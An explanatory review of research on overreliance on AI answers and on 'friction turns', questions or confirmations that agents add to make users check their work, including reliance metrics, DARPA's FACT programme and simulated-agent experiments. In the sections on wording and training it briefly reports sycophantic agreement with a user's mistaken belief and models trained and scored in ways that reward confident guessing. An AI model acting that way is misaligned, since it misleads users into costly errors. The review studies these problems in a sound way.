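# Friction turns in LLM agents as a remedy for overreliance on confident wrong answers

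## What is a friction turn, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose. An LLM agent also acts for its user, for example by booking tickets, editing files or sending messages. Both make mistakes, and people often accept them, which researchers call overreliance. One proposed remedy is the friction turn, a step that an agent adds to a conversation, such as a question, an explanation or a request to confirm, so that the user reflects or checks before going on.

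Suppose a woman can no longer use her train ticket and asks a booking agent whether she can get her money back. The agent replies that the ticket is fully refundable until departure and offers to cancel it. She accepts, but the ticket is an advance fare, which the railway does not refund, so she loses both the seat and the money. With a friction turn, the agent would write before cancelling anything, "I'm assuming this is a flexible ticket. What does it show under fare type?" She would look, see "Advance", and pay a small fee to travel the next day instead.

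The agent's first reply was a confident error, a wrong answer worded as certain. If she had held a flexible ticket, the same reply would have been correct, and the extra question would have taken half a minute without helping her.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer or action when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

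| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

All four cells describe what people do rather than how they feel about the system, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of their decisions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

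Overreliance is also usually unintentional, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025). In one of its examples, lawyers unknowingly cited six LLM-invented precedents in a court brief. The paper also counts inappropriate delegation as overreliance. This matters for agents because a user who hands over a whole task may never look at the individual steps.

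We can't judge a remedy only by whether people accept fewer wrong answers. For example, suppose an agent answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and four users respond in different ways.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Accepts half as often | 36 | 9 | 47 |
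| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches more of the errors | 72 | 6 | 86 |

A user who rejects every answer never over-relies on the agent, but gets no use out of it either. The second user has become warier of every answer without getting better at spotting errors, as the last user has. Compared with the first user, the second accepts 45% of wrong answers instead of 90%, but also rejects 55% of right answers instead of 10%, so both rates have changed by 45 points. A researcher who published only the figure for wrong answers would seem to have found a cure.

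*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) similarly distinguishes two causes: a poorly chosen overall rate of reliance, and errors of discrimination, where people misjudge whether they would do better to follow the AI or their own judgment. A friction turn that only makes people hesitate can change the rate. To improve discrimination, it has to give them a reason to hesitate more over wrong answers than over right ones.

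The last column of the table treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. A patient who accepts one wrong dose may lose far more than one who double-checks ten correct doses. Guo and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance for being binary. They also warn that people who seem to follow a bad decision rule may value the outcomes differently from how the researcher assumed. A general fall in acceptance may therefore be worthwhile where wrong answers cause serious harm. It has to be justified by preventing that harm, and the fall alone is not evidence that anyone has learned to recognise an error.

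### How researchers measure reliance

A user who accepts the AI's answer may have followed its advice, or she may have already reached the same answer herself. To distinguish these cases, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the advice confirms the first decision.

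Most of the common measures look only at the disagreements that remain. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three of them:

- Switch rate is the share of all first disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer.
- Overreliance is the share of first disagreements with a *wrong* AI answer in which the user changes to it.
- Underreliance is the share of first disagreements with a *right* AI answer in which the user does not change to it.

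Two users can have the same switch rate but different levels of overreliance and underreliance. Suppose each user first disagrees with the AI in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them and wrong in 10. The first user switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 and 6 of the 10, so underreliance is 25% and overreliance is 60%. The second user switches in 18 of the 20 and 3 of the 10, so underreliance is 10% and overreliance is 30%. Both users switch in 21 of the 30 cases, a rate of 70%.

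Many papers give the same information by reporting how often users respond to advice correctly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses relative AI reliance (RAIR), which is how often users who start out wrong take correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR), which is how often users who start out right resist wrong advice. When a question has only two possible answers, RAIR is one minus underreliance and RSR is one minus overreliance.

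A single overall score can mislead even when it is labeled "appropriate reliance." In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the higher score as a sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

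*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on which measures to use. Thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance under that name, and only 8 measured underreliance. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers as participants, so the results may not carry over to professionals working in their own field.

These measures are also hard to apply to a conversation, because they suit a single question with a known answer and a user who already has an opinion. The woman with the train ticket asked because she had no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an LLM's reply may be partly right, and that its influence builds up over many turns without a clear point at which the user accepts an answer. They suggest judging by outcomes instead, checking whether the user relied on the model and whether she reached her goal, days or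 weeks later if necessary. This fits real use better, although an outcome can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the AI.

An agent can estimate the probability that its own answer or action is wrong and use this error estimate to decide when to interrupt. A well-calibrated agent's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An overconfident agent is right less often than its stated confidence implies. A wrong answer with a low error estimate is a confident error, and an agent that asks questions only when its error estimate is high will give that answer without asking any.

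### What counts as friction

In software design, friction is normally a fault, such as an extra form or a needless click. Researchers who recommend friction for AI systems have defined it in at least two ways.

In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) define positive friction as intentional movements that slow an interaction down for long-term benefit. A speaker in a dialogue makes such a movement by, for example, asking a question, revealing an assumption or pausing. These movements may not be strictly necessary for the task, and the user may find them intrusive, but they can prompt reflection on uncertain assumptions "by both users and AI systems".

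*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a friction as a deliberate design element that increases the time, effort or mental load of getting an AI output by prompting people to consider the task at hand. The paper adapts this definition from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and gives the example of a second button that the user has to press before the model's answer appears.

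The two definitions overlap, but they put friction in different places. Collins and colleagues put it between the user and the output. The button gives the model no new information, so any benefit has to come from the user thinking harder or going without the model. İnan and colleagues put friction in the dialogue itself, where the reply to a question can correct the agent even if the user has not questioned anything. The train example shows both effects, since the traveller checks her ticket and the agent learns the fare type.

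A friction turn adds friction to a conversation to make the user reflect or check. İnan and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include questions an agent asks to fill a gap in its own knowledge, such as which part of town the user wants to stay in. They do not count every question as friction. "Want to try another option?" doesn't qualify because it simply moves the conversation along. They also accept that an agent that keeps probing and never acts will frustrate people and drive them away, at which point the friction is no longer positive.

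### The FACT programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has sponsored much of the work on friction in dialogue. In November 2023, it invited proposals for an 18-month project, Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) (*Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2023). DARPA was concerned that soldiers would accept an AI system's recommendations uncritically in work such as mission planning and intelligence analysis. The project's first phase was for algorithms and feasibility studies, and the second was for a detailed evaluation in a military application.

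DARPA's programme page, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, traces the problem to commercial incentives: companies want their models to be pleasant to use, and a "frictionless" experience may lead people to skip the checking. The page also claims that no existing system could identify when and how to add friction to a dialogue. DARPA was making the case for funding a new programme, and the page's examples of large models were GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the claim is no guide to what systems can do today. It does identify the main difficulty, since making an agent ask questions is easy but choosing when to ask and what to ask is hard.

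Two of DARPA's sample questions to users, "Have you explored other options?" and "What about this possibility?", would fit after almost any answer, right or wrong. In the last example, the machine lists its assumptions and asks whether they are valid. This is closer to the question about the fare type, because it points the user to something specific she can check.

DARPA's FACT program funded several research groups. *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (2024) announced a project led from Colorado State University with a partner at Brandeis University. Its premise was that LLMs tend to accept the assumptions in a user's input, even false ones, because they cannot track what the user believes. FACT also supported work by İnan and colleagues and by a team from the University of Southern California, the University of Maryland and the University of Sydney. These groups share DARPA's one-sided starting point,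 which was to prevent over-trust. DARPA's summary does not mention users who reject good advice.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

When researchers report that friction "works", they may mean that the agent completes more tasks, that people rely on it less, or that people rely on it more appropriately. Each of these can happen without the others.

Task success depends on both the agent and the user. If a question brings out a missing fact, the agent can do better even with a user who would have accepted any answer. İnan and colleagues report higher task success with some kinds of friction, but a language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and answered the agent's questions. No person had to notice an error, so the result is evidence about the agent's performance but not about human overreliance.

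The amount of reliance is easy to count, but the count can be misread, as the four invented users show. Collins and colleagues found that people looked at the model's answers less often with the extra button, with no significant change in accuracy. Reducing reliance without a detectable loss of accuracy may be worthwhile, for instance if the aim is to keep students thinking for themselves, but it does not establish that people consulted the model in the right cases.

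To measure appropriate reliance, a study has to compare how people respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) made that comparison in a user study of several interface designs. When the AI asked users questions, they became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones, and the improvement was statistically significant.

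## Why do people accept confident answers that are wrong?

The traveller with the advance fare could have checked the fare type on her ticket in a few seconds, but she accepted a reply that sounded certain and lost her money. Such mistakes have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A user who finds checking tedious needs different help from one who never suspected an error.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance on LLMs to the model, the system around it and the user. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that people decide whether to rely on a model by judging how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. Confident wording can make the model seem more reliable, and a hard question can make users less sure of themselves.

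### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice about effort rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. A person given an AI's answer can do the task herself, verify the answer, or accept it. The first two take time and thought but may bring a better result, while accepting takes almost no effort. People weigh the effort against the benefits, often without noticing, and take the option that seems most worthwhile.

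In the simplest version of this argument, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is what a mistake would cost her, and *c* is the cost of a check that would be sure to reveal it. If the traveller stands to lose £60 and looking at her ticket takes 50p worth of her time, she should look if she thinks the chance of an error is above 0.8%. If she could only check by waiting on hold to the railway, which she would pay £10 to avoid, the chance would have to be above 17%.

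A confident reply can change the result of this calculation without changing the facts. If the agent's tone leads her to estimate a 0.5% chance of error, even a glance at the ticket seems a waste of time.

This account explains why people don't over-rely in every situation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and that they override a virtual assistant when it misunderstands them. It makes sense to step in in both cases, because the email is important and the assistant's mistake is obvious.

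It also explains why adding an explanation to an AI's answer has often failed to reduce overreliance. When the question is about a passage of text, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage. When the task is to estimate the calories in a meal, checking the AI's figure for each ingredient may be as hard as guessing the total. Explanations should therefore help more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, a prediction tested in a series of maze-solving experiments.

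One objection to calling this behaviour a choice is that researchers usually describe it as unintentional. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that people can weigh their options subconsciously. That makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic can't observe what a person is supposed to have weighed, and a defender can always suggest new considerations after the fact. The theory is more useful for predicting how behaviour will change when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

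If this account is right, better models won't necessarily solve the problem. A user who checks an agent's answers soon finds an error if one in five is wrong, but if only one in 200 is wrong, she may check for weeks and find nothing, so she has good reason to stop. Ibrahim and colleagues add that errors become harder to detect as a model's outputs become more convincing, so each check also takes more effort.

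### Automation bias

Effort can't explain every case, because people sometimes follow an AI's advice when they already have good reason to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's advice more weight than it deserves, even when the advice conflicts with other evidence or one's own judgment.

Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, studied this kind of conflict with an experimental game. In each round, an investor starts with some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple the amount handed over, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. An investor who hands over £10 ends with £15 if the partner is honest and with nothing otherwise. Investing therefore pays on average only if the partner has more than a two-in-three chance of being honest.

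Partners change at random after every round. In one round, the investor receives advice about a new partner, based on that partner's past decisions and labeled as coming from either an expert or an AI. A control group plays without advice, which shows what most people would do with the same information. Because the advice comes only once, the investor has no chance to learn that it beats her own judgment. The researchers therefore treat following it against her intuition as a sign of overtrust.

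Klingbeil et al. (2024) reported that people followed AI advice at a cost to themselves. This is a stricter test than a quiz because participants had their own money at stake. But participants could not know in advance what a partner would do, so advice that lost money in one round may still have been reasonable.

It's also uncertain how much the AI label matters. A later student thesis used a simplified online version of the game and found no significant difference in how often people took advice from ChatGPT and from another participant. Schreck and colleagues describe the wider evidence as conflicting. In some experiments people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and in others they avoid it. Changing only how the researchers describe the human and the algorithm can reverse the result.

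Mistaken expectations may account for part of the bias. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell which statements were lies. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how poor it was, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the experimenters told them how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality. Participants relied on the poor adviser partly because they expected too much of AI in general.

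Telling people how accurate a system is may therefore help, but this is easier to do for a lie detector than for a chatbot, because a single accuracy figure for an LLM would cover subjects as different as cooking and contract law. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an illusion of competence in every field, and that people struggle to predict from a model's success at one task whether it will succeed at another.

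### Wording that hides doubt

Chatbots don't usually display the probabilities an LLM assigns to possible answers, so users have to judge its confidence from its words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined how often those words express doubt in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Between June and November 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts.

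With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked for one, the share rose to 65%, and models expressed certainty more often than doubt. The wording was some guide to accuracy, but answers that expressed certainty were still wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt and 75% for random guessing.

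The researchers then had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The players saw questions about little-known national capitals, along with only the opening words of Marvin's replies, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

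People also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. This matters more than the result for openly confident replies, because the models normally produced plain statements. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. A listener may assume that an unsure speaker would have said so, but that assumption is unfounded when a model rarely expresses doubt.

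In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer.

| Marvin's wording | Good choices while the wording was misleading | Good choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
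| Doubtful about five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

Another group, for whom Marvin's wording was reliable throughout, chose well 97% of the time, so people can evidently use expressions of doubt when they are accurate. A few confident errors did more lasting harm than a few needless doubts. Players who had seen the confident errors were still making more mistakes in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording had become reliable.

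These percentages probably overstate the effect of wording in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that the players couldn't answer, so the players had little besides the wording to judge by, whereas the traveller had a ticket to look at. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. They showed people each question with the model's written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The experiments had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

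The researchers looked for two differences between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In one group of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

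Both gaps narrowed when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, so the model's probabilities contained useful information that the ordinary explanations left out. However, the study measured what people believed, and someone who thinks an answer is probably right may still check it. The researchers also selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. On easier questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

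Other features of an LLM's writing can have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues mention citations and an orderly structure, which make an answer look like expert work, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If the traveller had written "My ticket's refundable, isn't it?", a sycophantic agent might have agreed, and she would have taken its agreement as independent confirmation of her mistake.

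Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023, and it remains unclear whether newer ones express doubt better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most frontier models (the most capable ones) still rarely decline to answer, but a model could answer every question while wording its doubts accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues say that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty, but they support this by citing Zhou and colleagues and a paper from 2023, so their claim is not independent evidence about the models people use now.

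### Training and tests that reward a guess

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the confident wording to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the study, the GPT and LLaMA-2 models that had gone through this process expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions did the opposite. The researchers also tested a publicly available reward model on phrases such as "I think it's". It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The phrases had no answers attached, so the low score for doubt couldn't have reflected an error.

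The human choices used to train such models showed a weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People didn't favour emphatic certainty either, and slightly preferred plain statements. They may have rejected some hedged answers for other reasons, such as finding them less useful. Still, a small preference can matter if the reward model learns it and training then applies it to every answer.

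In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for false answers, based on how developers train and test models. They compare an LLM to a student facing a hard exam question. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, the student should always guess. Most tests of language models mark answers this way, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that guesses.

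Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at the other 40. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it should get about 10 more right by chance and score 70, but its users receive about 30 wrong answers. If the test deducted a mark for each wrong answer, guessing would bring the score down to about 40, and the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

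If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses *k* marks and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer only when it's more than 50% sure if the penalty is one mark, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three. With no penalty, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

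Some of the best-known tests have this problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings. If developers only added separate tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements), the other tests would still reward guessing.

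This is a convincing explanation of why models guess, but a less convincing one of why they sound sure. A test that marks only the final choice gives "Probably B" the same score as "B". The confident tone more likely comes from human raters' preferences.

Researchers also disagree about how many false answers better scoring could prevent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the argument of Kalai and colleagues beside a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues, who conclude that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. If they are right, better scoring could reduce false answers but not eliminate them.

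Refusing to answer prevents some errors but can also withhold correct answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%, because it can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. An agent that gives its answer and asks the user to check a doubtful point could avoid some of that loss, if the user does check.

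### What people do with AI output in practice

Experiments can identify causes of overreliance, but they don't show how often people over-rely on AI in daily life. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about LLMs is scarce and that many of the known harms are isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable measures. They used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the number of incidents involving overreliance had risen as AI spread. But the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out the times people used AI without trouble.

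Evidence from ordinary conversations is more encouraging. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model classified each conversation by its stakes and by what the user mainly did with the output.

Users most often adapted the output substantially to their own needs, doing so in 46% of the conversations with the lowest stakes, such as drafting private notes, and in 52% of those with the highest, such as legal filings. As the stakes rose, use without any changes fell from 21% to 13%, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people make more effort when a mistake would have worse consequences. It could also reflect the tasks themselves, since a contract needs more tailoring than a private note whether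 or not anyone suspects an error.

Reworking an answer is also different from checking it. A user who adapts a draft contract to her company may keep a clause that misstates the law, and the classifier would still count her as actively engaged. If the traveller had read her ticket before accepting a correct answer, the classifier would probably have recorded unmodified use, because its only input is the conversation. The study doesn't measure whether the accepted answers were wrong, so it can't show how often people over-relied.

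The pattern is less clear for the most serious tasks. Adaptation fell from 60% in the second-highest tier to 52% in the highest, while the share of users who mainly asked for explanations or further detail rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues suggest that this might weaken human oversight where it matters most, but elsewhere they interpret the same increase as closer scrutiny before relying on the output. Either reading is possible, since an explanation can help users notice an error or make the error more persuasive.

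The labels are another source of uncertainty. To develop each one, the researchers compared a model's classifications with their own on 10 conversations from a public dataset. The classifications matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until they matched on every conversation. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new conversations, because the researchers had revised the instructions to fit those 10. Privacy protections also prevented them from checking the labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

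Anthropic supplied the data and ran the classification tool, but the researchers chose the questions and interpreted the results independently. The conversations come only from Anthropic's chatbot and exclude its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so the findings may not apply to people who hand over a whole task and see only the result.

Shao and colleagues also report "friction" in 49.7% of conversations, but they use the word for anything that slows a user's progress, including misunderstandings and false answers. The figure is therefore not evidence for or against questions that an agent asks on purpose. It does include cases in which users corrected a factual error by the AI, and 76.8% of those conversations had a productive outcome. But a false answer that the user accepts without comment may leave no trace in the conversation.

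## What can an agent say or do to slow a user down?

The traveller with the advance fare never questioned the agent's claim, so nothing in the conversation exposed the mistake. İnan and colleagues describe five ways the agent could have exposed it, which they call friction movements. They base these on earlier work by linguists and cognitive scientists on how people reach a shared understanding.

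The examples come mainly from two collections of conversations. In MultiWOZ, people book hotels, restaurants and trains through an assistant played by another person. In TEACh, two partners work on household tasks in a simulated home.

| Movement | What the speaker does | Example | What comes into the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States a belief that the speaker is acting on | "I assume you mean the center of town." | A guess that the listener can correct |
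| Reflective pause | Hesitates, or stops to change course | "Let's go back to lodgings for a moment." | Uncertainty or a change of plan |
| Reinforcement | Repeats something the speaker has already said | "Should I book it for 3 people for 2 nights" | A detail that the listener may have missed |
| Overspecification | Gives more detail than the listener asked for | "I was able to book two rooms for 5 nights" | Exactly what the speaker has understood or done |
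| Probing | Asks about the situation, the conversation or the plan | "What area in Cambridge would you like to stay?" | Something the speaker doesn't know |

The friction turn in the train example combined an assumption reveal ("I'm assuming this is a flexible ticket") with probing ("What does it show under fare type?"). A user can let a stated assumption pass without comment, and the agent may treat her silence as agreement. Adding a question about the ticket gives her a reason to look at it.

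The usefulness of overspecification depends on timing. "I'll cancel Friday's 9.15 to York and refund £60 to your card" gives the traveller several details to check, but this helps only if the agent writes it before cancelling. In the table's hotel example, the agent gives the details after booking. That may be early enough for a room with free cancellation, but it would be too late for a non-refundable train ticket.

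Reinforcement works less well when users can't check the repeated information against what they already know. In the hotel example, the agent had already mentioned the number of guests and nights in two earlier messages, and the user would know if either was wrong. But if the agent wrongly says that a ticket is refundable, repeating the claim gives the traveller no new evidence to judge it by.

### Pauses without a question

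A pause gives the user the least information about what might be wrong. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested silent pauses on 240 people. Each person did three tasks with a chatbot, such as writing a slogan or improving a draft email to a friend. Depending on the group, the chatbot began its replies after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and the software held them back until the time was up.

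The delay had no measurable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text, but it raised their ratings of the replies' thoughtfulness from 5.76 on a seven-point scale after 2 seconds to 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 5 described using the time productively, for example to plan their next request.

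A pause can therefore make an answer seem more thoughtful without making anyone think more about it. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where most of the researchers work, warns that people may trust slower systems too much. That goes further than the results, because trustworthiness ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups and the experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers. A pause may be more useful if the agent uses it to check the fare rules and then reports what it found.

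### Can people agree on what counts as friction?

To test their categories, İnan and colleagues hired 10 engineering undergraduates and gave them a short lecture on the theory. They later dropped one student's data because of validation errors. The students read conversations from MultiWOZ and TEACh and labeled each turn with one of the five movements or "No friction". They mostly worked on different conversations, but all labeled the same 21 turns so that the researchers could compare their answers.

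The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes choose the same label by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two students agree on 65% of turns and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42.

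The highest kappa for any two students was also about 0.42. When they had to choose among finer subtypes, such as questions about the situation and questions about the plan, the highest was about 0.38. İnan and colleagues call this fair to moderate agreement and compare it with two earlier projects on the structure of discourse, which reported about 0.5 and 0.28. But 0.42 is the result for the best of the 36 possible pairs among nine students. The sample is also so small that if one student relabeled one turn in the worked example, kappa would move by about 0.08.

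The paper attributes the disagreements to the fact that deciding when to use friction is subjective. A system trained on one student's labels would therefore learn that student's judgment, which the other students often didn't share. A high score against those labels would show only that the system had learned to imitate that student.

Combining several people's labels would remove some of the noise, but İnan and colleagues found that the majority view depended on which students they included. They used GPT-4o to label the conversations in their later analyses, partly for this reason and partly because it was cheaper. GPT-4o's average kappa with individual students was 0.34 across all turns and 0.20 on the shared ones, so a given student would often disagree with the labels used in those analyses.

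Better agreement on the labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a developer needs to know whether a turn prevented a mistake, and the label records only what kind of turn it was. İnan and colleagues suggest using their categories when people rate whole interactions, so that training can reward longer-term collaboration. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on training and aims to make LLMs act as "thought partners".

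### Friction in simulated conversations

İnan and colleagues then tested whether friction helps an agent complete its task. They used the three most common movements in their data, leaving out pauses and reinforcement. To add friction, they put a definition and examples of each movement in the agent's prompt.

In the booking test, the agent was AutoTOD, an existing system, running on GPT-4o-mini. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a written goal from MultiWOZ, and ended the conversation when it judged the goal met. GPT-4o-mini also decided whether the agent had succeeded. To succeed, the agent had to find the right hotel, restaurant or train and give the user all the details requested. The researchers used 100 conversations and averaged the results of three runs.

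The household test used ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent types commands to do tasks such as heating a potato in a microwave. GPT-4o-mini again played the user. The agent attempted 134 games, and it succeeded in a game if the right objects ended up in the right place and condition.

| Friction in the prompt | Booking success | Booking turns with friction | Household success | Household steps with friction |
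|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 0% | 51.5% | 0% |
| Assumption reveal | 59.0% | 24.9% | 52.2% | 12.2% |
| Probing | 59.9% | 31.2% | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| Overspecification | 61.9% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 19.6% |
| All three | 62.8% | 56.1% | 46.1% | 26.4% |

In the booking test, making all three movements available to the agent raised its success rate by 6.4 percentage points. The agent used only two of them, probing in 33% of its turns and overspecification in 23%. Conversations averaged 4.8 turns both with all three movements and with none, so the agent replaced ordinary turns with frictive ones instead of adding more.

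Probing was the only movement that clearly helped in the household test. It raised the number of successful games from about 69 to 79 and cut the average number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1. With all three movements, the agent succeeded in about 62 games, fewer than when it said nothing.

İnan and colleagues suggest that the agent ran out of steps. Each game has a step limit, and every remark takes a step that the agent could have used for a physical action. The agent averaged 8.5 dialogue turns with probing and 13.2 with all three movements.

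This is plausible, but the researchers present it as a conjecture. The percentages in the table fit a limit of 50 steps, which would have left the talkative agent about 37 steps for everything else. The silent agent averaged only 19.9 physical actions, so most games should still have fitted within the limit. However, a few games may have been much longer than average, and the agent's reasoning may also use steps. Alternatively, the longer instructions may have distracted the model. Rerunning the games with a higher limit would help to decide between these explanations.

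### Where the gains came from

In the household experiments, the agent without friction had no dialogue, while the agent with probing could ask questions such as "Where should I search for the knife in the kitchen?" A useful answer would save a lot of searching, which fits the large fall in physical actions. The benefit may therefore have come entirely from the extra information rather than from slowing down.

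Tests with simulated users also understate the burden of answering questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user with the goal in its prompt, so it could answer at once. A real traveller might not know what a fare type is, might be in a hurry, or might say yes without reading the question.

Another weakness of the booking test is that the judge decided whether the agent had succeeded by reading the conversation. Overspecification, the most effective single movement in this test, typically made the agent restate all the user's requirements when it confirmed a booking. This would make success easier for the judge to recognise even if the booking was no better. In the household test, which measured success by the state of the simulated home, overspecification added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

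The sample was also only 100 conversations, so a success rate of about 60% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points. Using the same conversations for every prompt makes the comparison more precise than that, but a gain of three or four points from a single movement is still weak evidence.

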